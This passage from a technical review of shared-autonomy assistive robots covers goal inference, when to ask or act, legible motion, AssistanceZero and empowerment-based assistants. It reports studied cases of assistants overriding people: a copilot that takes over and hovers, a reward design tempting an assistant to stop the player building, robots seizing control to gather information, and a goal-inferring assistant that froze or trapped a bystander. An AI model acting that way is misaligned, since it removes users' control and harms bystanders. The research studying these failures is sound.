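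Users' sense of agency fell as the robot's share of control rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, even though the robot helped with the right goal and users could stop at any time. The arm's paths also became shorter. In 120 trials by 24 people, longer paths tended to go with higher agency scores (r = 0.52). The robot's share affects both, so this doesn't mean a user must accept a longer path to feel in control. In some trials with a large robot share, the path was close to optimal and the agency score was still above neutral.

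Collier and colleagues suggest that a robot could partly monitor this feeling by measuring the angle between the user's command and the arm's motion. If the user pushes forward and an equally strong robot command points left, the arm moves 18 degrees off the user's direction when the robot's share is a quarter, 45 degrees when it is half, and 72 degrees when it is three quarters. Agency scores tended to be lower when this angle was larger. A robot could therefore reduce its share when the angle stays large, regardless of its estimate of the user's goal.

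The participants also chose their level of assistance with a dial while grasping a bottle or a golf ball. In 54% of the 192 trials, the average setting was at or near one half, which was also where the dial started. It was close to full robot control in about 20% of trials and fully manual in 5%. People left the dial alone in two thirds of trials, perhaps because adjusting it while steering took too much attention. The figures are therefore weak evidence about the best default, but they show that some people want almost complete automation.

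Collier and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to people with disabilities, who may experience agency differently. They describe two earlier studies that included such users. In Kim and colleagues' study, people with spinal cord injuries used an assistive arm for three weeks, either manually or with full autonomy. Autonomy took much less effort, but average satisfaction at the end was higher with manual control. Javdani and colleagues note that task times in that study were about the same either way, so users who preferred manual control weren't sacrificing speed. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study (2020), people with mobility impairments compared several ways of being fed by a robot and tended to prefer those that took more effort but left them more control. The wheelchair users in the studies by Styler and colleagues were more divided.

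Some users can't push back against a robot, however. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) notes that people with severe motor disabilities often rely on eye tracking, brain-computer interfaces or devices operated by sipping and puffing air. Steering an arm in three dimensions with two-dimensional eye movements is difficult, so these users may select an object and leave the motion to the robot. Lowering γ gives them control they can't easily use. For them, deference depends on a reliable command to stop the arm or choose again, and on the robot obeying that command even when it assigns a high probability to one goal.

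## When it pays to watch, to ask or to act so as to learn the goal

People who steer a robot with their eyes or breath can give it only a few inputs, and each one takes effort. When the user's goal is uncertain, the robot can help based on the evidence it already has, wait for another input, ask, or move to a place where the next input will reveal more. The best choice depends on how more information would change the robot's actions and how much getting it would burden the user.

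### Acting now, watching or asking

Suppose a robot assigns probability 0.6 to goal A and 0.4 to goal B. Helping with the right goal saves the user ten seconds, and helping with the wrong one costs ten. If the robot helps with A at once, the average saving is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 seconds

The robot could instead spend one second watching the user's next push. As in the two-cup example, a user who wants A pushes left with probability 0.8, and one who wants B does so with probability 0.3.

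| Next push | How often it happens | Probability of A afterwards | Best help | Average saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 60% | 0.80 | A | 6 |
| Right | 40% | 0.30 | B | 4 |

Watching and then acting therefore saves

0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 − 1 = 4.2 seconds

All the gain comes from the pushes to the right, because only those change what the robot does. If A were still the more likely goal after a push to the right, the robot would help with A anyway and would have wasted a second.

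Asking takes three seconds. If the user always answers truthfully, the robot gives the right help and saves 10 − 3 = 7 seconds. At this belief, asking beats watching one push and acting as long as the question takes less than 5.8 seconds. A three-second question is still better if fewer than 14% of the answers are wrong.

The best choice depends on the robot's belief. In the last column below, the robot watches one push and then either asks or helps, whichever is better.

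| Probability of A | Help now | Ask now | Watch one push, then ask or help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.0 | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.85 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 0.95 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 8.0 |

At 0.85, helping at once and asking at once are equally good. Watching is slightly better than either, because a push to the left makes the robot sure enough to help without asking, so it only has to ask after a push to the right. At 0.95, the robot should help at once, because asking takes three seconds and knowing the answer would save only one.

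### Why QMDP never asks

QMDP, the approximation behind the hedging arm, scores each action as if all uncertainty would disappear at the next step. It therefore credits both watching and asking with the full ten-second saving and subtracts only the immediate cost of each.

| Robot's choice | QMDP's score | Actual average saving |
|---|---|---|
| Help with A now | 2 | 2 |
| Watch one push, then act | 9 | 4.2 |
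| Ask, then act | 7 | 7 |

One push raises the average saving from 2 to 5.2 seconds before subtracting the penalty for pushing, so the information is worth 3.2 seconds, but QMDP values it at 8 seconds. The scores of 9 and 7 don't depend on the robot's belief, so a QMDP robot with these penalties would never ask, however unsure it was.

After the first push, the robot makes the same mistake again. Helping scores higher than 9 only when one goal has a probability above 0.95, so the robot keeps watching until then. With these likelihoods, that takes 5.6 pushes on average, and the robot then picks the right goal about 97% of the time. The net saving is about 3.7 seconds, which is roughly half of what asking would have saved and less than the robot would have saved by watching a single push and acting on it. If the two goals lie in the same direction, the robot's belief never changes and it waits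 forever.

The error does little harm when watching causes little delay. If each push delayed the task by a tenth of a second, the QMDP robot would watch about ten of them and save close to nine seconds, which is better than asking. Teleoperation often comes close to this because the arm can do something useful while it watches, as the feeding arm did when it turned the fork. Javdani and colleagues' defence of the shortcut therefore depends on inputs that cause little delay and differ from goal to goal. Both conditions can fail with a sip-and-puff device.

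### Moving to where the next input reveals more

A robot can also move to a position where the user's next input will be more informative. Suppose that from some position, a user who wants A would push left with probability 0.95, and one who wants B would do so with probability 0.05. A single push from there identifies the goal 95% of the time, which saves nine seconds before subtracting the detour and the one second spent watching. Moving there first is better than watching from the current position if the detour takes less than 3.8 seconds, and better than asking if it takes less than one second.

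Sadigh and colleagues studied an earlier form of this idea in *Information Gathering Actions over Human Internal State* (2016), in which an autonomous car interacted with a human driver at an intersection and chose its actions to draw out a revealing response. Gopinath, Thompson and Argall (2022), in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, applied it to assistive robots. Their program gives every nearby state s a score:

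D(s) = I(φ; g | s) − λ Σ_g b(g) ‖g − q‖

Here φ is the user's next input, g is the goal and q is the robot's position in state s. The first term is the mutual information, which measures how much the input would, on average, reduce the robot's uncertainty about the goal. The second term is the average distance to the possible goals, so the robot prefers informative positions that are also close to those goals. In the worked example, the robot's uncertainty about the goal is 0.97 bits. An ordinary push reduces it by 0.19 bits on average, and a push from the better position reduces it by 0.69.

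A state includes the control mode as well as the position. If two objects are both straight ahead but at different heights, a forward push doesn't show which one the user wants. Switching to the mode that moves the hand up and down makes the next push informative.

Gopinath and colleagues tested the method with nine people, who used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot to one of three or four goals. The user could move the robot horizontally, move it vertically or rotate it, but only one at a time. Before the test, the researchers recorded how each person operated the device, including how often an intended sip or puff registered as something else, so that the program could allow for such errors.

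The user and the robot took turns. During the user's turn, the robot blended in help toward the most likely goal, giving that help more weight when it was more certain. The user ended their turn by giving no command for about two seconds. If the robot was still unsure, it moved to the neighbouring state with the highest score. Otherwise, it moved toward the goal it had inferred. In the comparison condition, the robot always moved toward the most likely goal, or toward the average position if several goals tied. Each person made 24 attempts with each version, for 432 in all.

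When the robot moved so as to learn the person's goal, people changed mode less often (p < 0.01), took fewer turns (p < 0.001) and finished sooner (p < 0.05). They also spent a smaller share of each attempt operating the device (p < 0.001). The robot gave stronger help toward the correct goal (p < 0.01), though not for a larger share of the time. Success rates were similar, at 93% and 90%, as were workload ratings.

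The comparison robot also moved during its turns, so the difference came from where the robots moved and which mode they chose. But the task involved a point on a screen. People might react differently to a real arm that moved away from the object they were reaching for, because they would have to worry about where it would swing next.

### Taking the controls in order to learn

A robot that moves to gain information takes control away from the user, at least for a moment. In this experiment, the user couldn't interrupt the robot's turn. Gopinath and colleagues call the robot's moves "nudges", a term from behavioral economics for changing how a choice is presented without removing any options or making them harder to choose. A change of control mode doesn't quite fit that definition, because a user who wanted the old mode has to make an effort to switch back.

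The participants' ratings suggest that some of them felt this. On average, they rated the robot that moved to learn higher for working out their goal quickly, but rated the comparison robot higher for helping them move toward the goal. The recorded times and mode switches suggest instead that the robot that moved to learn helped more. One explanation is that users see a move toward the goal as help, but not a sideways move that makes their next input clearer.

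The worked example leaves out the user's wish to stay in control because it counts only seconds. If the detour takes half a second, the robot saves 7.5 seconds by moving to learn the goal, compared with 7 by asking. If the user would give up more than half a second to stay in control, the robot should ask. Gopinath and colleagues kept the robot's moves short to make them feel less like a takeover, and they suggest letting users choose how far the robot may go.

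An earlier design left the decision with the user. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), eight people controlled a real six-jointed arm with a joystick or with three switches in a headrest. They could press an extra button to put the arm into the mode in which their next movement would best reveal their goal. The robot didn't move on its own to gather information, and the user could change the mode back at any time. In one task, they reached for one of five objects. In the other, they poured from a cup into one of two containers and then put the cup down in one of two places.

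The button significantly reduced total presses with the headrest, where changing mode manually is slow. With the joystick, people made fewer mode changes, but their presses of the new button cancelled out the gain. Task times didn't differ significantly. People succeeded in 148 of 160 attempts with the button available and in 94 of 96 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most preferred having the button, but only half found it user-friendly. The program took more than two seconds to choose a mode, and some people asked for the revealing mode, then left it immediately without moving the arm. Gopinath and Argall suggest that these people didn't understand how their movements would help the robot.

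Both methods reward information even when it wouldn't change how the robot helps. At the start of the feeding task, knowing which bite the user wanted would have made no difference, because the robot had to turn the fork the same way for all of them. A robot that chose its moves by information alone might still have tried to find out. The distance term favors informative places closer to the goals, but it doesn't measure how much time better knowledge would save. Brooks and Szafir (2019) addressed part of this problem in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, with a framework that weighs information gathering against progress toward the user's goal.

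### Showing the user what the robot believes

A misunderstanding is easier to fix if the user can see it. Chen and colleagues let people feel which way the arm was about to go, through its resistance. Liu and colleagues use the arm's motion itself. Their robot takes the likeliest goal, θ*, and chooses the action a that maximizes

λ L(a) + Q(a)

Q(a) is the distance from θ* after the action, with its sign reversed, so it rewards progress. L(a) measures legibility, which is how clearly the motion points to θ* and not to another goal:

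L(a) = log P(a | s, θ*) − log max over θ ≠ θ* of P(a | s, θ)

P is the Boltzmann model that the robot already uses to interpret the user's pushes. Here the robot uses it to calculate how likely a user would be to choose each of the robot's possible motions under each goal. L is zero if a motion is equally likely under the inferred goal and its closest competitor, and 0.98 if the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.3. The weight λ sets how much progress the robot will give up for clarity. When λ is zero, the robot takes the most direct path.

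Suppose the robot has inferred that the user wants the tissue and not the cup beside it. If the arm takes the direct path, the user can't tell what the robot has inferred and has to keep steering in case it is wrong. On the legible path, the arm swings out to the tissue's side early, so a user who wants the tissue can let go of the stick and let the robot finish the reach. If the user wants the cup instead, they can see the mistake and push back while the robot's hand is still far from both objects. Here the robot moves so as to inform the user, whereas in the block game the pedagogic user chose moves to reveal the goal to the robot.

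In a simulation, twenty people steered a dot toward one of two targets only about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point. The researchers paused 300 attempts halfway through and asked whether the robot had understood and which target it had inferred.

| Weight on legibility (λ) | Said the robot understood | Named the robot's inferred target correctly | Intuitiveness (1–10) | Collaboration (1–10) |
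|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 54% | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| 5 | 96% | 96% | 6.7 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 99% | 99% | 8.4 | 7.0 |

With no weight on legibility, people did little better than guessing between the two targets. A weight of 5 brought nearly all of the improvement. At a weight of 10, the robot's motion was easier to read, but some participants found the robot too assertive.

Fifteen other people then used a real arm to reach for one of two small boxes eight centimetres apart. Legible motion raised average ratings for intuitiveness from 5.1 to 8.3 and for collaboration from 5.3 to 8.2. The average strength of people's joystick input fell by 27%. Reaches took 11.1 seconds instead of 9.9 because the arm no longer took the shortest path, so the total input per reach fell by less, roughly 18%.

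Legible motion takes the extra 1.2 seconds to communicate the robot's goal. In the worked example, wrong help leaves the user twenty seconds worse off than right help. If legible motion let the user replace wrong help with right help early enough to avoid that whole loss, it would make up for the extra time by doing so in 6% of reaches. Where the robot is hardly ever wrong, the main benefit is that the user can stop steering sooner.

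Neither study measured how well people correct a mistaken robot, although this is half of the case for legible motion. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test confident wrong inferences, and that clear, forceful motion toward the wrong object could be harder to ignore. With the settings they used, the user's share of control falls to 20% when the robot is certain and close to its target. If the user pushed in exactly the opposite direction, the arm would still move in the robot's chosen direction at 60% of full speed. The user might therefore notice the error sooner but be unable to stop it by pushing. All of the tests used only two targets. With many objects, a path that rules out one competitor may point toward another.

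### One policy for learning and helping

In many designs, one part of the system works out what the person wants and another part then pursues it. Rohin Shah and colleagues call this reward learning, and in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020) they argue that a single policy for both jobs can do better. Explaining the argument on the podcast TalkRL, Shah credited the underlying model to Fern's group and to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The paper's contribution was to set out why that model is preferable to its rivals.

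In Shah's example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who is at the office and can't answer questions. She may want apple, blueberry or cherry. All three need the same crust, so the robot can make that first, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie.

A robot that has to finish learning before it acts can't follow this plan. Suppose Alice will be home in thirty minutes, the crust takes thirty minutes and the rest takes ten. If the robot waits for her, asks and then bakes, it needs seventy minutes plus the time it takes to ask. It could guess now and finish in forty, but if the three fillings are equally likely, it will make the wrong pie two times out of three. A single policy for learning and acting lets it make the crust while Alice is out, ask her when she gets home, and finish the right pie in forty minutes plus the time it takes to ask.

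A robot using QMDP would correctly make the crust first, just as the feeding arm turned the fork. But QMDP assumes that the robot will know the filling at the next step whatever it does. If waiting a moment carried a smaller penalty than asking, the robot would wait beside the finished crust, even with Alice in the kitchen. A robot can hedge across goals without planning for what it will learn, but it couldn't arrive at Shah's plan that way.

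A single policy can also limit its questions to those that matter for what it is going to do. Shah imagines a household robot that tries to learn everything about its owner's preferences before it starts work. It asks when they like to eat dinner, which is reasonable, but also what color they would paint their house and where they would want to hide if aliens arrived from Mars. Each answer would tell the robot something about the owner's reward function, but a person wouldn't ask the last two questions, because the situations in which the answers matter will probably never come up. To rule out such questions, the learning part needs the acting part's forecast of what the robot is likely to do. A single policy has this forecast, so it can postpone a question until the answer is likely to matter.

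A robot sometimes doesn't need to ask what people want because the answer is already visible. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, another paper Shah discusses on TalkRL, he and his colleagues start from the fact that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Vases are easy to knock over and can't be put back together, so an intact vase on a table is evidence that somebody wants it unbroken. The robot can infer this without watching anyone, but only if it knows how vases behave. The evidence also reflects what people have put effort into, which isn't always what they would say they care about.

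A third advantage is that the robot can learn from what a person does and help them during the same task. If Alice starts collecting ingredients for a pie, the robot can see this and fetch the mixing bowl and the egg beater. In the usual form of inverse reinforcement learning, a person first demonstrates the whole task, often by teleoperating the robot, and the robot later does it alone. In shared autonomy, the robot learns from the user's pushes during the same reach in which it helps. Predict-then-act partly separates learning from helping again, because the robot gives no help until it has settled on a goal.

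Shah and colleagues show formally that reward learning is equivalent to an assistance problem split into two phases, a first in which the robot may only communicate with the human and a second in which it may only act. The best policy without this restriction does at least as well, because it could also ask everything first and then act. A reward-learning robot that is still uncertain when the first phase ends can maximize the average reward over the possibilities, as the robot in the paperclip game does after its one demonstration, but it can't plan to find out more.

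The size of the advantage depends on how much there is to learn during the task. If Alice were at home and questions took no time or effort, a robot that asked first would bake the right pie just as quickly. A reward learner can also improve between tasks, for example by watching Alice bake today and helping her tomorrow. The single policy has the largest advantage when the person is sometimes unavailable, when questions take a lot of time or effort, or when a task happens only once.

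The paper compares ideal agents. Shah says it examines mathematically what an optimal agent would do, without considering how to build one. To learn and help within a single task, a robot must also already understand how the kitchen works and which dishes are likely, or it won't be confident enough to fetch the bowl. Planning for future answers also requires the heavy computation that QMDP was designed to avoid.

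Shah also distinguishes how developers train a system from how it behaves afterwards. Developers might use human feedback to train a system that keeps learning about its user while it works, or one that pursues a fixed estimate of what people want. If the system is a large neural network, training selects whatever network scores well. To gain the advantages of assistance, the network itself would have to track its uncertainty about the user and account for it when planning. The argument for a single policy doesn't show that training would produce such a network.

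## Assistance when the possible goals cannot be listed

Shah's baking robot had three fillings to choose from, and most of the arms in the earlier experiments had a few known objects. A designer can easily list the possible goals for a plate with three bites of food, but not for a kitchen, where a person might want to open the oven, wipe a plate or do something the designer never thought of. Some researchers have built assistants that learn useful responses to a user's commands without a list, propose goals as they go, or predict the goal in small pieces. Others have built assistants that do not model goals and instead try to increase what the user is able to do.

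### A copilot that learns from key presses

Reddy and colleagues built a copilot with no list of goals, no model of the user and no model of how the vehicle moves. They tested it on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Only the player can see the flags. The copilot receives the craft's position, speed and tilt, plus the player's current key press, which it treats as one more sensor reading.

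A neural network estimates Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s, using rewards instead of costs and including the key press in the state. Part of the reward comes from a fixed formula that penalizes speed and tilt. The rest comes at the end of each attempt, as a large bonus for landing at the right site or a large penalty for crashing or leaving the screen. Training moves each estimate closer to the reward that followed plus the estimated value of the best next action. If moving left after a left key press tends to end in a good landing, its estimated value rises, and the program doesn't have to represent the landing site explicitly.

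The copilot doesn't simply take the action with the highest value. It subtracts the value of the worst action from all the others, which gives Q′, and keeps every action that satisfies

Q′(s, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s, a*)

where a* is the best action. From these it takes the one most like the player's command. The setting α therefore fixes how far the copilot defers. At α = 1 every action passes, so the player's command always goes through. At α = 0 only the best action passes, and the key press matters only as information.

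Suppose the craft is falling too fast, and the player fires the left thruster with the main engine off. The table gives made-up values of Q′.

| Steering | Main engine on | Main engine off |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 3 |
| None | 10 | 2 |
| Right | 7 | 0 |

At α = 0.6, an action needs a value of at least 4, and the player's command falls below that. The most similar action that meets the threshold is steering left with the main engine on, so the copilot keeps the player's steering and adds thrust. With α above 0.7, the command would go through unchanged. With α below 0.1, the copilot would also drop the player's steering.

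The scale runs from the worst action to the best, so one disastrous option makes the copilot more permissive about all the others. If steering right with the engine off were certain to cause a crash, and the value of that action fell by 90, the player's command would score 93 out of 100 and pass easily, although it would be no safer than before.

Twelve people played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the copilot, with α at 0.6. All of them landed more often and crashed less often with help. The pairs both landed and crashed more often than the copilot alone. Players found that the copilot was somewhat inconsistent and steadied the craft too much, which slowed the descent. When a player pressed nothing, α dropped to 0 and the copilot took over, so the researchers added a key that meant "do nothing" to let players coast on purpose.

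Four people then flew a real four-rotor drone to a landing pad while pointing its camera at one of four objects, such as a red chair. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had to film. α was 1 whenever the pilot pressed a key and 0 otherwise, so the pilot's commands always overrode the copilot's. Pilots tended to turn the drone toward the object first and then leave the flying to the copilot. They consistently reached the pad with the copilot's help, which they rarely did alone. Reddy and colleagues call this evidence mainly anecdotal because the group was small. Still, full deference did little harm here because the pilot and the copilot were good at different parts of the job.

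The copilot needs a lot of practice, and it has to learn from the user whether each attempt succeeded. In simulation it trained for between 236 and 800 attempts, depending on the pilot, and what it learned didn't always transfer to other pilots. One simulated pilot only steered toward the landing site and never fired the main engine. When flying with this pilot, a copilot trained with it landed in 46% of attempts, while one trained with a slow-reacting pilot never did. The copilot also responds only to the current key press, so it can't build up evidence about the goal over time, as an assistant that maintains a belief can. When Reddy and colleagues gave the copilot a list of goals and a roughly correct model of the user, it did better with Bayesian goal inference than with raw key presses.

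### Proposing goals from the scene

Fu and colleagues keep the belief over goals but let the list change during use. They treat each goal as a particle in a particle filter, a standard method that represents a belief as a set of weighted guesses and can add or drop guesses as it goes. In these terms, the earlier arms drew up their guesses once, at the start. The new program repeats the following steps:

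1. An object detector turns the camera image into a description in words.
2. A language model reads the description, along with the goals the user has already completed or rejected, and proposes many goals in a fixed form such as Open(Oven). The program groups proposals that mean the same thing.
3. Each goal starts with a probability equal to its share of the proposals.
4. The user's joystick input updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule.
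5. Once one goal passes 0.8, the robot runs a short piece of code written for that goal and blends a little of the resulting motion into the user's.

To decide when it has enough proposals, the program estimates the chance that another one would repeat a goal it already has:

C = 1 − f₁ / n

where n is the number of proposals and f₁ is the number of goals that have come up exactly once. If five goals have come up once in 20 proposals, C is 0.75 and the program keeps going. If only two have come up once in 40, C reaches 0.95, and the program stops and drops those two. The list is therefore long in a cluttered kitchen and shrinks once the user has opened the oven. But it holds what a language model thinks people usually do in such a scene, so someone with an unusual aim may find that the program has dropped it.

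The likelihood of a push depends on the angle φ between the push and the motion the robot would make for each goal:

P(u | x, g) ∝ exp[ β (cos φ + 1) ]

With β = 1, a push along the motion for the oven and perpendicular to the motion for the sponge multiplies the odds of the oven over the sponge by about 2.7. The program also caps each probability at 0.95.

If the push is more than 90 degrees away from the motion for every goal, the program gives full control back to the user and asks the language model for new proposals. When several objects surround the hand, this test will often miss an unlisted goal, because a push toward it will be within 90 degrees of the motion for a listed one. The robot's small share of control limits the harm, because at 10% a user who pushes directly against an equally strong robot still gets 80% of full speed. The program's list of goals is open-ended, but the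 program helps only with the most likely goal and so doesn't hedge between several.

Users can change how the arm does a task as well as which task it does. The program records the path whenever someone completes a task, and the language model uses the recording to write or rewrite the code for next time. People in the grasping study who disliked the hedging arm's path could not change it in this way.

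Twelve people compared this system with plain joystick control and two other recent assistants, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS steers with a large pretrained network, and users told it their goal aloud. CASPER infers a single goal and then carries out the whole task itself. When the researchers had supplied code for the tasks in advance, people succeeded more often and finished sooner with the new system than with SAPS or CASPER. In a scene with no supplied code, people had to steer through everything the first time they used the new system. By the third time, all of them succeeded within the 90-second limit, compared with about 67% for SAPS. People had three tries only with the new system, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

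The new system was no faster and no more successful than plain joystick control, but it reduced the time people spent steering, and eleven of the twelve participants preferred it. Less steering could matter a great deal to someone who finds each input tiring, but the participants were volunteers from a university campus with an average age of 22.

### Predicting a house one block at a time

A language model can propose a dozen plausible tasks for a kitchen, but it can't propose a useful fraction of the more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses in Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft game. Their AssistanceZero program makes a separate prediction for each of the 1,100 cells in the building grid rather than guessing whole houses. For each cell, a neural network gives the probability of each of ten block types, including air, for a total of 11,000 probabilities.

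These are enough to work out what a move is worth because the game scores blocks one at a time. If a block has probability p of being right, placing it earns on average

p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

An assistant that looked only one move ahead would place any block that was more likely right than wrong. Like turning the fork, digging out the ground inside an outline the player has drawn in Minecraft helps with many possible goals. It is right for nearly every house with that outline, so the assistant can do it before it knows anything about the roof.

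To look further ahead, the program extends AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go by trying out sequences of moves in simulation and spending most of its effort on the promising ones. AlphaZero knows the rules and what counts as winning. A building assistant doesn't know what the player will do next or which blocks will score, so AssistanceZero's network learns to predict both. Each simulation starts from the history h of the game so far and runs as follows:

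1. The search picks the assistant action a with the largest value of Q(h, a) + c π(a | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a)). Q is the average result of that action in earlier simulations, π is the network's first opinion of it, N counts how often the search has tried it (or any action, for N(h)), and c sets how much the search explores.
2. It draws a player action from the network's prediction and works out the new state of the grid.
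3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the predicted block types.
4. It adds both actions to the history and repeats these steps until it reaches a history it hasn't seen before. There the network makes new predictions and estimates the reward still to come.
5. It uses the total to update Q for every action along the way.

QMDP lacks the new predictions made in step 4. If the player's next block would probably reveal the shape of the roof, the search can count that much information, and no more, as a benefit of waiting. The search is used mainly in training, when the network learns from games in which the true house is available for comparison. After training, the network's first choice of action did just as well without search.

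With one simulated player, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, while the best assistant trained with PPO, the standard algorithm that had learned to do almost nothing, built 7%. Laidlaw and colleagues got even that result from PPO only by rewarding it for the assistant's own blocks alone. They warn that this could be dangerous because, unlike a shared reward, it gives the assistant an incentive to stop the player from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

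They also compared AssistanceZero with two assistants trained by imitation. One learned to predict what a builder would do next, much as code-completion tools do, and acted only when it was confident. The other received further training on recordings of an expert assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Predicts the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
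| Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The comparison is a little unfair to imitation, because the expert assistant appeared in only nine recorded games. More recordings might have produced a better imitator. The researchers didn't test full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for training chatbots. They considered it hard to apply to single moves in a building game.

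After ten minutes, simulated players trained purely to maximize reward, including one that approximates the Boltzmann-rational user, had finished at least 99% of the house, while real people had finished 80%. Players trained only to imitate people were too slow, and the most accurate of them had finished 41%. The best compromise used imitation to suggest moves and search to choose among them, and reached 75%. The assistants trained with purely reward-maximizing players performed worst, which is a concern for the many shared-autonomy systems that rely on the Boltzmann rule.

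Sixteen people then each built one house several times: alone, with AssistanceZero, with the imitation-trained assistant and with a human expert. Laidlaw and colleagues note on the project's website that none of the assistants, including the human, had seen the houses before. People needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human. Several were impressed by how well AssistanceZero learned from their corrections.

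The players were copying a blueprint on the screen, so they had no reason to change their minds, and the experiment didn't test whether the assistant would detect it if they did. The assistant had also trained on other houses from the same collection. It needs a large sample of possible goals, though not a full list, and nobody has such a sample for what people want from a robot arm at home.

Later projects have used this approach. Gensyn's *Introducing BlockAssist* announced an open-source version that retrains itself on each user's play, but did not report how well it works. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adapts assistance games to conversation. The finding about simulated players seems to hold in conversation too. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026)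 found that chatbots improved for real users after training with a simulator fitted to human messages, but not after training with a language model that merely role-played a user.

### Keeping the user's options open

An assistant can also help without any estimate of the goal. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, train it to increase the user's empowerment, a measure of how much someone's actions can affect what happens. For a state s, it is

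E(s) = max I(A₁, …, A_T; S_T | s)

where I is mutual information, the A's are the person's next T actions and S_T is the state they lead to. The maximum is over all the ways the person might choose those actions. If every action has a certain outcome, E is just the logarithm of the number of different states the person could reach.

In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. A person who can reach only the hall has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. Opening doors B and C lets them reach three places, which raises their empowerment to log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. Opening A or D as well adds nothing, because A is too small for the person and D leads to the same room as C. The robot can therefore choose to open B and C without knowing which room the person wants.

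Du and colleagues compared this with goal inference in a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks. The table shows the results when the person started in the centre, surrounded by four blocks.

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one of them right | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.3 |
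| Infers the goal from every square in the grid | 50% | 2.27 |
| Maximizes empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |

Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no new evidence, and nothing moved again. An empowerment-maximizing assistant would have cleared the block. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two methods because goal inference is faster when its list of possible goals is short and correct.

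Exact empowerment takes too long to compute during a game, so in a study of Lunar Lander the researchers simulated ten random futures from each state and measured how much the craft's final positions varied. They added this measure as a small bonus to the reward of a copilot like the one Reddy and colleagues had built. Twenty people landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it (p < 0.0001). The copilot still received a reward for landing at the right site, so the result shows only that empowerment is useful in addition to feedback about the goal. When the researchers made the bonus too large, the copilot took over and hovered, because a craft in the air has more possible futures than one that has landed.

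The random simulations work poorly in larger settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) instead measures "effective empowerment", the mutual information between the person's current action and later states, given how that person behaves. Someone who goes left or right equally often has one bit if the two choices lead to different places, and none if a locked door means that both end in the same place. One network learns to predict future states from the person's action and another learns to do so without it, and the assistant's reward is the difference between their scores.

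In a cramped kitchen in the cooking game Overcooked, this assistant scored 91 points with a simulated cook, compared with 39 for an assistant that tried to infer the cook's reward and 69 for one that acted at random. Myers and colleagues did not test this assistant with real people.

They also proved a link between effective empowerment 𝓔 and the reward J that a Boltzmann-rational person earns on average:

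√𝓔 ≤ (β / e) J

Here e is about 2.718. High empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the assistant looks far enough ahead, that the person can eventually reach every state, and that their possible goals are spread evenly over all states, which is rarely true of people. The guarantee is also only for the average over many possible goals, so it doesn't protect a person whose goal needs a different kind of help.

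An assistant that values options may also work against a person who wants to give some up. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that has a child and can then choose from fewer holidays. A pilot who lands the spacecraft also gives up options. Effective empowerment is zero for someone who always makes the same choice in a given situation, however many options are available. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) has since applied the idea to coding assistants, which are meant to leave important decisions to the programmer.

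### The person who isn't being helped

All these assistants serve one user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to a five-by-five grid with walls and boxes. The user and the bystander each walk toward their own goals, and the assistant moves boxes for the user. They define the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over the game is lower than with an assistant that acts at random. They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant and counted how often this happened.

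| What the assistant can do | Maximizes the user's empowerment | Infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

This definition counts any drop, however small, so an assistant that was as likely to help the bystander as to harm them would score about 50%. Most of the figures are therefore hard to read as evidence of systematic harm, though the 96% can be read that way. The assistant that inferred the user's goal repeatedly froze the bystander when they tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues think it treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. The empowerment-maximizing assistant modeled the bystander as moving at random, so it had less reason to stop them.

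The assistant also harmed the bystander in other ways. In one layout, it pushed boxes toward the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the game. In another, the bystander started out trapped in a corner, and the assistant left them there because the user never needed to go to that corner. These harms occurred because the assistant's objective doesn't include the bystander. In an assistance game, the bystander would count only as far as the user cared about them.

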